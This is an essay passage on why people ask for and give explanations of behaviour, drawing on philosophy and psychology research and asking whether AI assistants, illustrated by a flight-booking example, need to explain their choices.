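# Why people explain themselves to one another, and whether AI systems need to

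## What it is to explain behaviour, and to need an explanation

An explanation of behaviour is an account of why someone did what they did. People ask one another for such accounts at work, at home and in court, and often volunteer them. Philosophers have tried to define what makes an account explanatory, and psychologists have collected and sorted the explanations people give. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have tried to build machines that can explain their outputs, work now called explainable AI. AI systems today book travel, write software and manage schedules for people. Researchers disagree about whether such systems need to explain what they do, and whether their explanations should serve the same purposes as human ones.

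An example helps to distinguish the concepts. You and a colleague are flying to another city to meet a client at one o'clock. You expected your colleague to book the ten o'clock flight, as she usually does, but she books the seven o'clock, and you ask her why. On the next trip an AI assistant makes your bookings, and it too picks the seven o'clock flight when you expected the ten. The idea for this example comes from *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book on AI systems that take account of what people expect of them.

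### Why-questions and foils

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Tim Miller (2018) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences to find what AI researchers could learn from them. He defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which is a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. For example, "did she book the seven o'clock flight?" becomes "why did she book the seven o'clock flight?", and the person asking assumes that she did. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this idea of explanation its influential form in 1980. *Telling Stories Without Words* (Andrews, 2009) uses van Fraassen's view that an explanation is good only in relation to a particular why-question.

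The question about the flight is still incomplete. You might wonder why your colleague chose seven o'clock rather than ten, why she flew rather than taking the train, or why she made the booking herself rather than leaving it to the travel office. Philosophers call what happened the fact, and the alternative the asker has in mind the foil. "I have to be there by one" is a fair answer if the foil is staying at home, but it doesn't help if the foil is the ten o'clock flight, which also lands in time.

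Lipton's *Making a Difference* begins with the philosopher David Lewis's proposal for answering questions that have a foil. Lewis says that to explain why this happened rather than that, we should cite a cause of this which would not have been a cause of that. His example was his own trip to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash had invited him, and an invitation from Monash would not have caused him to go to Oxford. Lipton replies that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain the choice. Lipton therefore looks for an actual difference, a cause of the fact with nothing corresponding to it on the side of the foil. Your colleague gives you one if she says that the client offered to talk at nine, before the meeting, and that the seven o'clock flight lands in time for that conversation. Lipton admits that the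 account is unfinished. He leaves open how to define "corresponding", and what to do when several differences favour different choices, as they would if the early flight also cost more.

Foils make questions easier to answer as well as more precise. Lipton imagines that the owner of a car belching black smoke receives a complete list of the causes and laws that produced the smoke. The list may not help, because many of those causes also keep the engine running, and removing one could stop the car. A more useful question is why the car is smoking rather than running normally. The owner can then ignore everything the two situations share, including things the owner knows nothing about, and look only for the fault.

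Not all philosophers accept that every explanation has a foil. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* describes one view that all scientific explanations are contrastive, another that none are, and a third that the two sides differ only in their choice of words. Khalifa, a contrastivist, points out that explaining why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry is different from explaining why she did well in chemistry rather than biology. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whose work Miller reports, argue instead that a curious person may just want to know how something came about, with no alternative in mind. They think people typically ask contrastive questions when something unexpected has happened. This weaker claim is enough for explanations of behaviour, because a person surprised by an action had expected a different one, which serves as the foil.

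The word "explanation" covers both an activity and its product, the answer itself. Miller splits the activity into a cognitive process, working out the causes of an event and selecting a few of them, and a social process, getting the result across to another person. Your colleague may have the right answer and still leave you puzzled if she mentions "the nine o'clock" and you have never heard of the client's offer. Software can fail in the same way if it computes which inputs led to a booking but displays them in a form that no traveller can use.

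### Covering laws and human action

The most influential account of explanation in twentieth-century philosophy of science has no recipient in it. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, and it has the following form:

```
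C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular conditions that held beforehand
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws
---------------
E                  description of what happened
```

Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and is now in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the column falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does, so the column rises. They set four requirements for such an argument. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, the deduction must require general laws, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. Anyone who had such an argument beforehand could have used it to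 predict the event.

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanations of human action fit the same form. A goal lies in the future and may never come about, so it cannot cause an action, but a person's desire for the goal and her belief about how to reach it both exist before she acts, so they can be among the conditions. In the flight case, the conditions would be that your colleague wanted to talk to the client at nine and believed that only the seven o'clock flight would get her there. A true law is harder to state. "People do what they believe will get them what they want" is false as it stands, because people have competing wants and sometimes act on none of them. Hempel and Oppenheim conceded something close to this when they discussed a 1946 crash in cotton prices, which newspapers had traced to one large speculator's fear for his holdings. They granted that the explanation was incomplete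 because nobody could yet state the relevant regularities of behaviour precisely. They also warned that people easily invent motives for an action after it has happened.

Even a complete argument of this kind can fail to answer the question being asked. Lipton observes that the usual covering-law argument explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass, because one of its premises is that the glass holds. Andrews adds that people explain one another's behaviour for their own purposes. They start when an observer finds some behaviour odd, and they stop when it no longer seems odd. A full neurological description of a person just before an act might satisfy a scientist and leave a friend as baffled as before. Andrews also concludes that an everyday explanation need not be true to count as one, so long as the person who seeks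 it believes it. This seems right as a description of what people accept, but it is too lenient a standard for colleagues who have to plan around each other's actions, since a false story about the flight could satisfy you and still ruin your plans for the morning.

### Reasons, causal histories and enabling factors

The psychologist Bertram Malle based his theory of how people explain behaviour on the distinctions that people themselves draw, above all between what someone does on purpose and what merely happens to them. People explain unintentional behaviour by citing causes, as they would for any physical event. They explain intentional behaviour in several ways, most often by giving reasons. In *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, Malle, Knobe and Nelson define reasons as the contents of the mental states, chiefly beliefs and desires, in light of which and on the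 grounds of which an agent formed an intention to act.

Anyone who gives a reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" stops making sense if the speaker adds that Anne didn't know he had helped. The speaker also assumes that the reason made the action sensible, in that Anne wanted a certain result, believed the action would lead to it, and so formed the intention to act.

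Neither assumption holds for what Malle calls causal-history explanations, which cite the background from which an agent's reasons arose, such as personality, upbringing, culture or mood. Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, illustrate the difference with a woman named Jessie who punishes her son. "She thought he had broken the window" gives her reason, whereas "She is a tyrant" gives only background, because Jessie never thought that, being a tyrant, she ought to punish him. Enabling factors instead explain how an agent managed to do what she already intended, as when someone finishes all her work because she drank a lot of coffee.

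Malle (2000), in *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, turns the theory into a procedure for sorting explanations. The coder asks whether the explainer saw the behaviour as intentional; if not, the explanation cites a cause. If so, the coder asks whether the explanation accounts only for the action's success, which makes it an enabling factor, or also for the intention. In the latter case it is a reason if the agent had it in mind when deciding, and a causal history otherwise. The early flight could attract all four types:

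| Type | The colleague | The AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cause (unintentional) | She clicked on the wrong line | The airline's page reloaded and the selection moved |
| Reason | She wanted to see the client at nine | The calendar showed a meeting at nine, and its task was to get you there on time |
| Causal history | She is an anxious traveller | Its developers trained it to leave wide margins |
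| Enabling factor | The flight still had seats | It had access to the company's payment card |

Whether an AI system has beliefs and desires in the full sense is disputed, but the table does not depend on the answer. In the table, an assistant's "reasons" are only the information it used and the goal it was pursuing when it selected the flight.

People give more reasons when they explain their own intentional actions, and more causal histories when they explain other people's. In the first of six studies, Malle and colleagues asked 139 students to write down the last explanation they had tried to give of someone else's behaviour and the last they had tried to give of their own. For intentional actions, students explaining themselves gave on average 1.31 reasons and 0.62 causal histories, while students explaining others gave 0.70 reasons and 1.14 causal histories. These students used causal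 histories more than earlier samples had, so the size of the gap may not be typical, but the later studies found a gap in the same direction. Malle and colleagues attribute it partly to access, because actors usually know their reasons and observers have to guess, and partly to actors' wish to look rational and in control of their choices.

The difference matters to anyone who has to work with the one who acted. If you know your colleague wants to see the client at nine, you also know she will probably switch to the ten o'clock flight if the client cancels. Knowing that she is an anxious traveller gives you a rough idea of her future bookings but helps little with this one. Observers who have to guess tend to explain behaviour by character traits, which is one practical reason to ask the one who acted.

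### Justification, description and disclosure

A justification is an argument that an action or decision was a good one. Miller, following earlier work in explainable AI, notes that it need not describe how anyone actually reached the decision. Suppose the seven o'clock flight was also the cheapest, but your colleague never looked at the fares. The low price justifies her booking but doesn't explain it. An explanation can also fail to justify. If she tells you that she wanted to speak to the client without you in the room, you understand why she booked the early flight and may think worse of her for it. People tend to act on considerations they take to be good ones, so explanations and justifications often coincide and are easy to confuse. An AI assistant that produces a sensible argument for the early flight has given you a justification, but the argument is a faithful explanation only if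 it cites what in fact produced the booking.

Hempel and Oppenheim open their paper by distinguishing explanation, which answers "why?", from description, which answers "what?". If the assistant tells you that it has reserved an aisle seat on the seven o'clock flight, paid for it and updated your calendar, it has given you a description, however detailed.

Showing someone the whole mechanism is not an explanation either. Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes from a system and displaying it is only causal attribution. The recipient would still have to find the part that bears on the question, and most lay users could not. Sreedharan and colleagues make a related point about formal proofs that a decision was the best available, which can involve gigabits of supporting material that another program may be able to process but a person will not. A complete record of the computation behind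 your booking would contain the cause you are looking for, along with everything that would have been the same if the assistant had chosen the ten o'clock flight.

### Who receives an AI system's explanation

Explainable AI is research and design aimed at making AI systems' decisions and behaviour understandable to people. Miller describes two complementary ways to do this. Designers can make a system favour decisions that people find easy to follow, and they can have it explain its decisions explicitly. He sees explainable AI as a problem of interaction between people and machines that more AI alone will not solve.

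Much of the work concerns single classifications, as when a program labels an image and then highlights the pixels that counted most towards the label. Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish this from explainable behaviour, where a system takes a series of actions in pursuit of a goal while people watch or take part. The early flight is an example of the second kind, because you need to know what plan it serves to make sense of it.

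Sreedharan and colleagues also distinguish the roles people have around such a system. A debugger looks for faults to correct them. In the flight case, this might be an engineer at the company that built the assistant. Because finding faults is her job, she will put up with technical detail that a traveller could not follow. An observer watches the system act without sharing its task, like an office manager who reviews the week's bookings. A collaborator shares a task with the system, as you do when you plan your day around the flights it books. We can add the person affected, who may never use the system but has to live with its decision. The standard example is an applicant whom a bank's software has refused a loan. Another is an employee who must take whatever flight the company's assistant assigns to her.

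An explanation that suits one of these people may be useless to another, just as a doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a fellow doctor. Most published work on explainable AI has focused on explanations for debuggers, according to Sreedharan and colleagues. The discussion below focuses on the collaborator and covers the others where their claims differ.

### Three senses of "need"

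Saying that AI systems need to explain themselves can mean that people want explanations from them, as you do when the assistant's booking puzzles you. This is a psychological claim, which researchers can test by studying when people ask, what they ask about and what happens to their attitude when they get no answer.

Needing an explanation can also mean that the joint work goes worse without one. Suppose the assistant chose the seven o'clock flight because your calendar still shows the meeting at nine, although the client has moved it to one. If the assistant told you its reason, you could correct the calendar and sleep three more hours. Without that explanation, you could lose the morning even if you never wondered about the booking. To test whether explanations improve joint work, researchers have to compare how well people and systems perform together with and without them, not how much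 people like them.

Needing an explanation can also mean being owed one. The employee who has to catch the assigned flight may have a claim to know why, so that she can challenge the decision, even if she isn't curious and knowing wouldn't make the company's travel run more smoothly. This is a moral or legal claim, and measurements of satisfaction or performance cannot settle it on their own.

Sreedharan and colleagues offer four reasons for making AI systems explainable, which fall under different ones of these senses. One concerns what people want. They argue that people expect explanations from each other and so will expect them from machines they interact with naturally. Two more concern the joint work, since people can teach a system their real preferences by exchanging explanations with it, and can discover the unexpected ways in which it fails. The last reason, that people must be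 able to contest high-stakes decisions, bears chiefly on what people are owed, although Sreedharan and colleagues also expect contestability to increase trust.

Objections divide in the same way. Some sceptics say that social networks make millions of recommendations and no users ask for reasons. If they are right, this is evidence about what people want from trivial recommendations, but not about whether they would choose better if they were given reasons. Other sceptics expect AI systems to become more intelligent than any human being, and argue that a duty to explain obviously correct decisions would only hold them back. Their argument is about the quality of the results, so it doesn't address the employee with the seven o'clock flight, who may accept that the assistant found the best schedule for the company and still ask why she is the one who has to get up at four.

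## Why people ask for explanations

People don't ask for explanations of most of what others do. You may not know why your colleague chose an aisle seat, but you will probably never ask. You are more likely to ask why she took the seven o'clock flight when you expected her to take the ten o'clock. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, people ask for an explanation when someone's behaviour doesn't match their mental model of that person. A mental model is what one party believes about another's aims, abilities and situation, and uses to predict what the other will do. When your colleague explains that the client offered to talk at nine, she corrects your model, and the early flight is then what you would have predicted.

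### Surprise at correct behaviour

On this account, behaviour can call for an explanation without being wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes the best possible chess move. An adult has no complaint about the move, but it doesn't fit what the adult believes about toddlers. Perhaps an older sister whispered the answer, the child pushed a piece at random, or she can really play. Each explanation leads to a different prediction about her next move. Similarly, an AI system that always chose well would still puzzle people who didn't know how capable it was or what information it had.

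People don't question behaviour that matches their expectations, so they can overlook a mistake when they share the error behind it. Suppose the client moves the meeting forward to nine and the message reaches neither you nor the assistant's calendar. The assistant books the ten o'clock flight, you find nothing odd about that, and you miss the meeting.

Sreedharan and colleagues give teaching as a second occasion for explanations. One person may want another to understand the real rationale for a decision, or to believe that a good decision wasn't a fluke. If the toddler can say that her move saved the queen from a bishop, the adult has some reason to expect more good moves. Such a conversation can correct either person's model, and it helps them locate a misunderstanding. If your colleague says "the client can talk at nine" and you reply that the client withdrew the offer yesterday, you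 know that you disagreed about the client's plans and not about whether an extra conversation is worth an early start. She can rebook, and you don't have to argue about priorities.

Sreedharan and colleagues also expect people to ask for fewer explanations as they get to know each other, because they become more familiar with each other and trust each other more. As your model of a colleague comes to match how she works, she surprises you less often, until the two of you can collaborate almost without words. Sreedharan and colleagues describe trust as a willingness to put oneself in a vulnerable position. People who trust someone may put off asking for an explanation even when that person's behaviour baffles them. They think robots that work with the same person for a long time can earn this trust, and will then have less need to be easy to interpret.

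These claims are plausible, but they cite no experiments for them, and the two reasons have different consequences. With familiarity, you are no longer surprised, and you lose little by not asking if your model has become accurate. With trust, you are still surprised but don't ask why. You might see the seven o'clock booking, assume that the assistant had its reasons and set your alarm for four, while the calendar still shows the wrong time for the meeting. Someone who asks an assistant fewer questions after a year may understand it better or may just have stopped checking, and you can't tell which from the number of questions alone.

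### How hard an event is to explain

People don't always ask for an explanation when a prediction fails. If you expected a colleague to fly and then a strike grounds every plane in the country, you can immediately explain why she takes the train instead. Some things you didn't predict are also too unremarkable to wonder about, such as her ending up in seat 14C.

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, offer a theory that fits such cases. They argue that the surprise people feel is an estimate of how much mental work it takes to explain what happened. An event and what led up to it bring related knowledge to mind, which the person uses to link the two while keeping rough track of the effort. Someone who is surprised to find her keys missing from her pocket quickly gets over it when she remembers putting them in her bag. Foster and Keane suggest that Margaret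 Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because everyone knew that she was old and ill, whereas few people had a ready explanation for his.

Not all psychologists accept this. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, which also treats surprise as the trigger of explanation, mentions a rival view that surprise reflects a discrepancy or a failure of prediction. Sreedharan and colleagues' account is closer to that view. The two views often give the same answer, because events that people failed to predict tend to be hard to explain, but they differ on the train journey during the strike.

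Foster and Keane tested their theory in eight experiments with students at University College Dublin. In the first, 40 students read 16 short stories and rated on a seven-point scale how much each ending would surprise them. In one story, Louise withdraws 200 euros, puts the money in her wallet, goes shopping and finds that she has lost the wallet. In another, Bob, who has wanted to quit his job for months, marches into his boss's office in a rage and hugs his boss. Most people can think of several ways to lose a wallet, but Bob's hug is harder to explain. Stories like Louise's averaged 3.74 and stories like Bob's 5.19. This result alone doesn't favour either theory, since five other people had sorted the stories by how reasonable their endings were, and a less reasonable ending is presumably also less probable.

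In the second experiment, Foster and Keane gave half of another 40 students an extra sentence that supplied part of an explanation, such as that Louise's handbag was open or that Bob had just been offered a promotion. The extra sentence lowered the average rating from 4.41 to 2.90 and had the most effect on the stories that were hardest to explain. Students also took about a second longer to rate the hard stories, as one would expect if they were still searching for an explanation.

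In the third experiment, Foster and Keane kept the beginning of each story the same and varied the ending. In one story, Rebecca swims at the beach, dries herself off and notices that her skin has turned either red or turquoise. Before rating their surprise, half the students wrote down the first explanation they could think of, while the others answered simple questions about the story. Those who wrote an explanation were less surprised, with an average rating of 4.40 against 5.27. Even unconfirmed guesses reduced surprise, which fits Andrews's point that an explanation can satisfy people without being true. In a later experiment, Foster and Keane asked for three explanations instead of one, and surprise at the easier endings went back up.

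Foster and Keane also tried to separate how hard an ending is to explain from how probable it seems. Before each ending, 32 students saw a keyword that pointed either towards a good explanation or away from one. The misleading keywords raised the average surprise rating from 4.52 to 5.37. Another 32 students saw the same material and estimated how probable each ending was, and the keywords had no overall effect on their estimates. Foster and Keane conclude that surprise is not just a sense of low probability. The results suggest this, but a group of 32 could easily miss a modest effect, and these students gave the harder endings much lower probabilities than the easier ones.

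Some of the stories are about intentional acts, such as Bob's hug, but others are about things that happen to people, such as a lost wallet or turquoise skin. Foster and Keane grouped the stories by difficulty, not by whether anyone had acted on purpose. Their participants also judged events in other people's lives and had nobody to question. The experiments therefore support the idea that surprise depends on how easily people can explain an event, but they don't measure whether surprised people go on to ask for an explanation.

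### What people expect to gain from an answer

Surprise depends on how an event compares with what someone already believes. A person deciding whether to ask "why?" might also consider how valuable the answer would be. In *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity* (2020), Liquin and Lombrozo compare these two kinds of consideration in three studies with 867 participants recruited online.

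The first study used 40 "why" questions from a section of the website Reddit where people ask for simple explanations, such as why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them and why most pencils are yellow. Each of 195 participants saw eight questions and rated how curious they were about each answer, then rated each question in 13 other ways. Some of these ratings concerned what participants already knew or believed, such as how surprising or new the fact was and how well it fitted their beliefs about the world. Others concerned what they expected to gain from the answer, such as whether it would teach them something, be useful later or apply to similar cases. Participants then chose three of their eight questions and read the answers. They were more likely to choose the questions they had said they were more curious about.

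The three best predictors of curiosity were all forward-looking: whether the participant expected to learn something new, whether there was anything to learn from the answer, and whether the answer would be useful in future. The backward-looking ratings together accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in curiosity, and adding the forward-looking ones raised this to 51 per cent. The ratings were much worse at predicting which answers people chose to read. The backward-looking ones alone accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in those choices, and all the ratings together for 9 per cent. Part of the strong link with curiosity may be due to the study's method, because the same people rated their curiosity and their expectations in one sitting on similar scales.

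The first study used questions that somebody had been curious enough to post. For the second, Liquin and Lombrozo added questions that people seldom ask, such as why dogs are a type of canine. They also found that the ratings fell into three groups, which they called learning, export (use beyond the case at hand) and backward-looking considerations (mainly surprise and novelty). In the third study, they tested the grouping on new questions from the same part of Reddit and on questions that Reddit users had posted under pictures. The table shows how strongly each group predicted curiosity when the other two were held constant. A value of 0.38 means that a rise of one standard deviation in that group went with a rise of 0.38 standard deviations in curiosity.

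| Questions | People who rated them | Learning | Export | Surprise and novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posted questions and seldom-asked ones about animals | 187 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| New posted questions | 114 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Questions about unfamiliar pictures | 128 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The remaining 243 participants rated questions about facts, such as where someone had taken a photograph.

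Surprise and novelty mattered most for the pictures. Liquin and Lombrozo had expected this, because a picture that someone has never seen is more likely to surprise them than the colour of pencils. The picture questions are also the closest to the flight case. One is why only one of two dogs photographed on a snowy hill is on a leash, which is a question about what the owner did. Most of the other questions in the studies concern science and familiar objects, and people who have seen ice cubes crackle for years have had time to stop being surprised by them. Workplace behaviour is more like the pictures, because it is new each time and the observer has to react on the spot. The first two rows of the table are therefore not enough to conclude that surprise plays only a small part there.

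One result counts against a simple version of the mental-model account. Once Liquin and Lombrozo controlled for the other ratings, people were slightly less curious about facts that fitted badly with their beliefs about the world. Ratings of how easily people could imagine that things had been otherwise also predicted curiosity poorly. Liquin and Lombrozo warn that they measured each idea with a single question, and that a poor fit might explain why a question arises but not how curious people become. A belief about the world in general is also different from a model of a particular colleague. The result doesn't undermine the idea that why-questions have foils, because you can want to know why the assistant chose seven o'clock rather than ten whether or not the ease of imagining the ten o'clock booking made you curious.

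In *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation* (2018), an earlier pair of studies, Liquin and Lombrozo asked people how strongly a fact "demands" an explanation, which may differ from how curious they are about it. Expected learning, expected usefulness and the need for an expert to answer were among the strongest predictors, and surprise was nearly as strong. A repetition with 98 new participants gave similar figures.

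Both sets of studies are correlational, so they can't show that expecting to learn something makes people curious. Liquin and Lombrozo also chose not to study the social purposes of explanations, such as shifting blame, persuading and impressing people. That is reasonable for a study of learning, but it leaves out much of what happens when one person asks another about her conduct. Someone who asks "Why did you book the seven o'clock flight?" may be complaining. They may already know the reason and want an apology or a different flight.

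If surprise and expected benefit both matter, people should be choosy about which surprises they ask about. You would probably ask about the early flight if the assistant is going to book all your trips this year, because the answer will help you predict its later choices. If you are using it for the last time, you may not bother. Liquin and Lombrozo suspect that future usefulness counts for more when someone has a practical purpose, such as fixing a bicycle's squeaking brakes, and people who share a task with an AI system usually have one. But nobody in these studies had a partner or a shared task, so this remains a prediction.

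### Explanations and prediction

Lombrozo argues in *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (2011) that explanations are useful, which gives people a good reason to ask for them. Explaining helps people to predict and control what happens, she argues, because it leads them to find general patterns. She quotes the social psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote that if he found sand on his desk he would want to know where it came from. His reason was that he could do nothing about the sand unless he traced it to some underlying cause, rather than idle curiosity. Some philosophers hold that people value explanations for their own sake, as a source of understanding, and Lombrozo grants that it can feel that way.

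Lombrozo's main evidence comes from experiments she ran with Joseph Williams. Participants studied eight robots from an alien planet, four of each of two types. A fairly obvious feature sorted 75 per cent of the robots correctly, and a subtler one sorted all of them. Williams and Lombrozo asked some participants to explain why each robot belonged to its type. Others described the robots, thought aloud or studied them however they liked. The researchers then took the robots away and tested which rules people had found. Most participants had found the 75 per cent rule, but those who had explained were more likely than any other group to have found the rule that always worked. All the groups had seen the same robots, so the explainers must have got more out of them. Lombrozo interprets this as evidence that people who try to explain something look for a pattern that covers every case.

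This habit has drawbacks. In further experiments by Williams, Lombrozo and a colleague, no general rule covered all the cases, and prompting people to explain delayed their learning. Presumably they kept looking for a rule when they would have done better to memorise the exceptions. Explaining also narrows what people notice. Preschool children who explained a gear toy later understood its workings better than children who had only watched it for the same length of time, but the watchers remembered the gears' colours better.

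Two experiments with children concern behaviour, which is closer to a colleague's decisions than robot types and gears are. In the first, which Lombrozo also describes, preschoolers heard about a character who had to choose between two foods, such as a vanilla and a strawberry milkshake, one of which had a leaf or something similar in it. Sometimes the children had to predict the choice, and sometimes they had to explain it. They took the contamination into account more often when explaining. They talked about germs and "yucky stuff" that they had not thought of when predicting, so trying to explain a choice brought out knowledge that would have helped them predict it.

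*The structure and function of explanations* (Lombrozo, 2006), an earlier review, describes the second experiment. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman told children, most of them three years old, about a bear that takes a nap while someone moves an object. Children of this age usually predict that the bear will look where the object really is, because they don't yet see that it will act on its mistaken belief. One group explained the correct answer to 24 such problems over 12 sessions. A second group had the same number of problems and the same feedback, but explained only half of them. The first group did better afterwards, and only its members could solve a new type of problem. The second group also had fewer sessions, so some of the difference may come from the spacing of the practice. Even so, the experiment suggests that explaining what others do can teach a child something general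 about how beliefs govern behaviour.

In all these experiments the learners produced the explanations themselves, whereas someone who asks a colleague "why?" wants to receive one. A study by Bob Rehder, which Lombrozo reports in the same review, comes closer to that. Participants learned that a member of an invented category, such as a kind of ant, had a certain property, and judged whether another member had it too. Without an explanation, they relied on how similar the two were overall. When Rehder told them which feature caused the property, they looked for that feature instead, and overall similarity hardly mattered. The same lesson applies easily to travel. If you know only that your colleague took an early flight to Lyon on a Monday, you might expect another the next time she goes to Lyon or travels on a Monday. If she tells you about the client's offer, you will expect an early flight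 whenever a client can talk before the meeting.

An explanation can also mislead people about later cases. Lombrozo points out that explanations based on false beliefs help those beliefs persist. The experiments in which there was no general rule to find suggest a further risk with AI systems. If the assistant sometimes chooses at random between two equally good flights, you could spend weeks looking for the principle behind its choices when you would be better off learning that there isn't one.

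### Overrating one's own understanding

People don't seek explanations they think they already have. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation and rated their understanding again. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and gave a final rating.

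People rated their own knowledge lower after they had tried to explain. They had overrated their knowledge of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) later studied this overconfidence in children between kindergarten and fourth grade, and other researchers have reported it in experts.

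Liquin and Lombrozo point out that people who overestimate what they know are unlikely to notice a gap in their knowledge, or to find an event surprising, even when an explanation would help them. A traveller who has used a booking assistant for a year may feel sure she knows how it weighs price against sleep, and so never ask.

Such confidence may come partly from confusing knowing how to use a thing with understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that "how does this work?" can be a request for either kind of knowledge. Someone who asks it while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. The traveller knows how to get the assistant to pick a flight, and could mistake this for knowing how it picks one. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) describes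 another possible source of confidence, the belief that one already knows whatever a search engine or an AI system could quickly supply. It adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they think it comes from an authority. An AI system that explains itself fluently could therefore leave people with fewer questions without improving their understanding.

The evidence for the illusion comes mainly from devices and natural phenomena, so it is uncertain whether the illusion extends to behaviour. A booking assistant is a device with a hidden mechanism, so it is a likely candidate. The case is weaker for human conduct, because people judged their knowledge of film plots fairly accurately, and plots consist largely of what people do and why. However, remembering a plot is easier than explaining why a real colleague did something.

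Psychologists have also begun to doubt that people rate their knowledge lower after trying to explain something only because they discover gaps in what they know about it. In three preregistered studies, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that trying to explain one thing lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of very different things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, they reported knowing less about how snow forms. The drop may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence as well as the discovery of a particular gap. If the same holds when people explain what AI systems do, asking the traveller to explain the assistant's last booking could make her more willing to ask questions, but wouldn't necessarily direct her to the ones that matter, such as whether the calendar is right.

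## Why people explain themselves

People often explain what they did before anyone has asked. Someone who arrives late to a meeting mentions the traffic while taking off her coat. She already knows why she is late, and the others in the room may not care. Her reasons for explaining must therefore differ, at least partly, from the reasons people have for asking for an explanation.

An example from Andrews is useful for comparing theories of why people explain themselves. Klara, a dependable member of a book club, misses a meeting. In the original story, someone who has talked to Klara tells the others that she had a doctor's appointment. Suppose instead that Klara tells them herself the next week. She may be protecting her reputation, choosing her words to make a particular impression, or helping the others understand and predict her.

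### Justifying oneself and persuading others

In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), a summary of their 2017 book, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber argue that people produce reasons mainly for one another. They first observe that people reach most beliefs and decisions without thinking of reasons, as when a driver takes a familiar turn. They think the ability to reason explicitly evolved for exchanging reasons with other people, and that reasoning alone is a by-product. Many other psychologists think humans have this ability because it lets them correct their own mistakes.

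On their theory, people exchange reasons for two purposes. The first is to justify themselves. Humans cooperate with many people outside their families and have to judge who will make a reliable partner. They see only part of what others do, and most of that is ambiguous, so they also depend on gossip. This gives everyone an incentive to influence how others interpret their behaviour. In an interview with New Humanist, Mercier and Sperber give the example of a driver who takes a long way round because she knows about roadworks on the usual route. If she can't explain this to the colleague beside her, he will think she has no sense of direction. Klara's absence could likewise mean that she was ill, bored with the club or unreliable, and the other members will talk about it.

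The second purpose is to persuade. If the colleague is driving and doesn't trust his passenger's sense of direction, she has to tell him about the roadworks to get him to change his route. Mercier and Sperber say that listeners protect themselves from lies and errors by believing people who seem competent and well-meaning, but they then miss true information from people they don't trust quite enough. An argument helps because listeners can judge it on its merits. *Why do humans reason?*, the 2011 paper that first set out the theory, covered only persuasion, and Mercier and Sperber added justification in the book.

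The same reason can serve both purposes. If Klara says that her doctor sees patients only on Tuesday evenings, she justifies her absence and also gives the club a reason to meet on another day. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, see no clear line between the two. They give the example of a participant in an experiment who blames a bad answer on being "too tired to think", which explains the answer without justifying it.

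### Biased speakers and demanding listeners

If people produce reasons to defend themselves and persuade others, they should mostly look for reasons on their own side. Klara gains nothing by listing reasons she could have moved her appointment. Mercier and Sperber also expect people to be lazy about the quality of their reasons, because working out in advance what will convince a particular listener is harder than saying something ordinary and improving on it if the listener objects. Klara might begin with "something came up" and mention the doctor only if somebody looks doubtful. Listeners should be more demanding, so that weak reasons don't mislead them, but willing to accept a strong reason even when it goes against what they believed.

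In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested both halves of this prediction with the same arguments. In their second experiment, 174 people in the United States gave quick answers to five logic problems. They then saw the problems again, wrote an argument for each answer and had the chance to change it. Writing an argument made little difference, as 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. They were about as likely to give up a right answer (13 per cent) as a wrong one (17 per cent), so arguing for an answer didn't help them notice that it was wrong.

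In the last part of the experiment, participants evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people. For one problem, the researchers told participants they had given a different answer than they really had, and presented their real answer and argument as somebody else's. Among those who didn't notice, 58 per cent rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 69 per cent for arguments supporting wrong answers and 43 per cent for those supporting right ones. The share of right answers in this group rose from 43 to 64 per cent.

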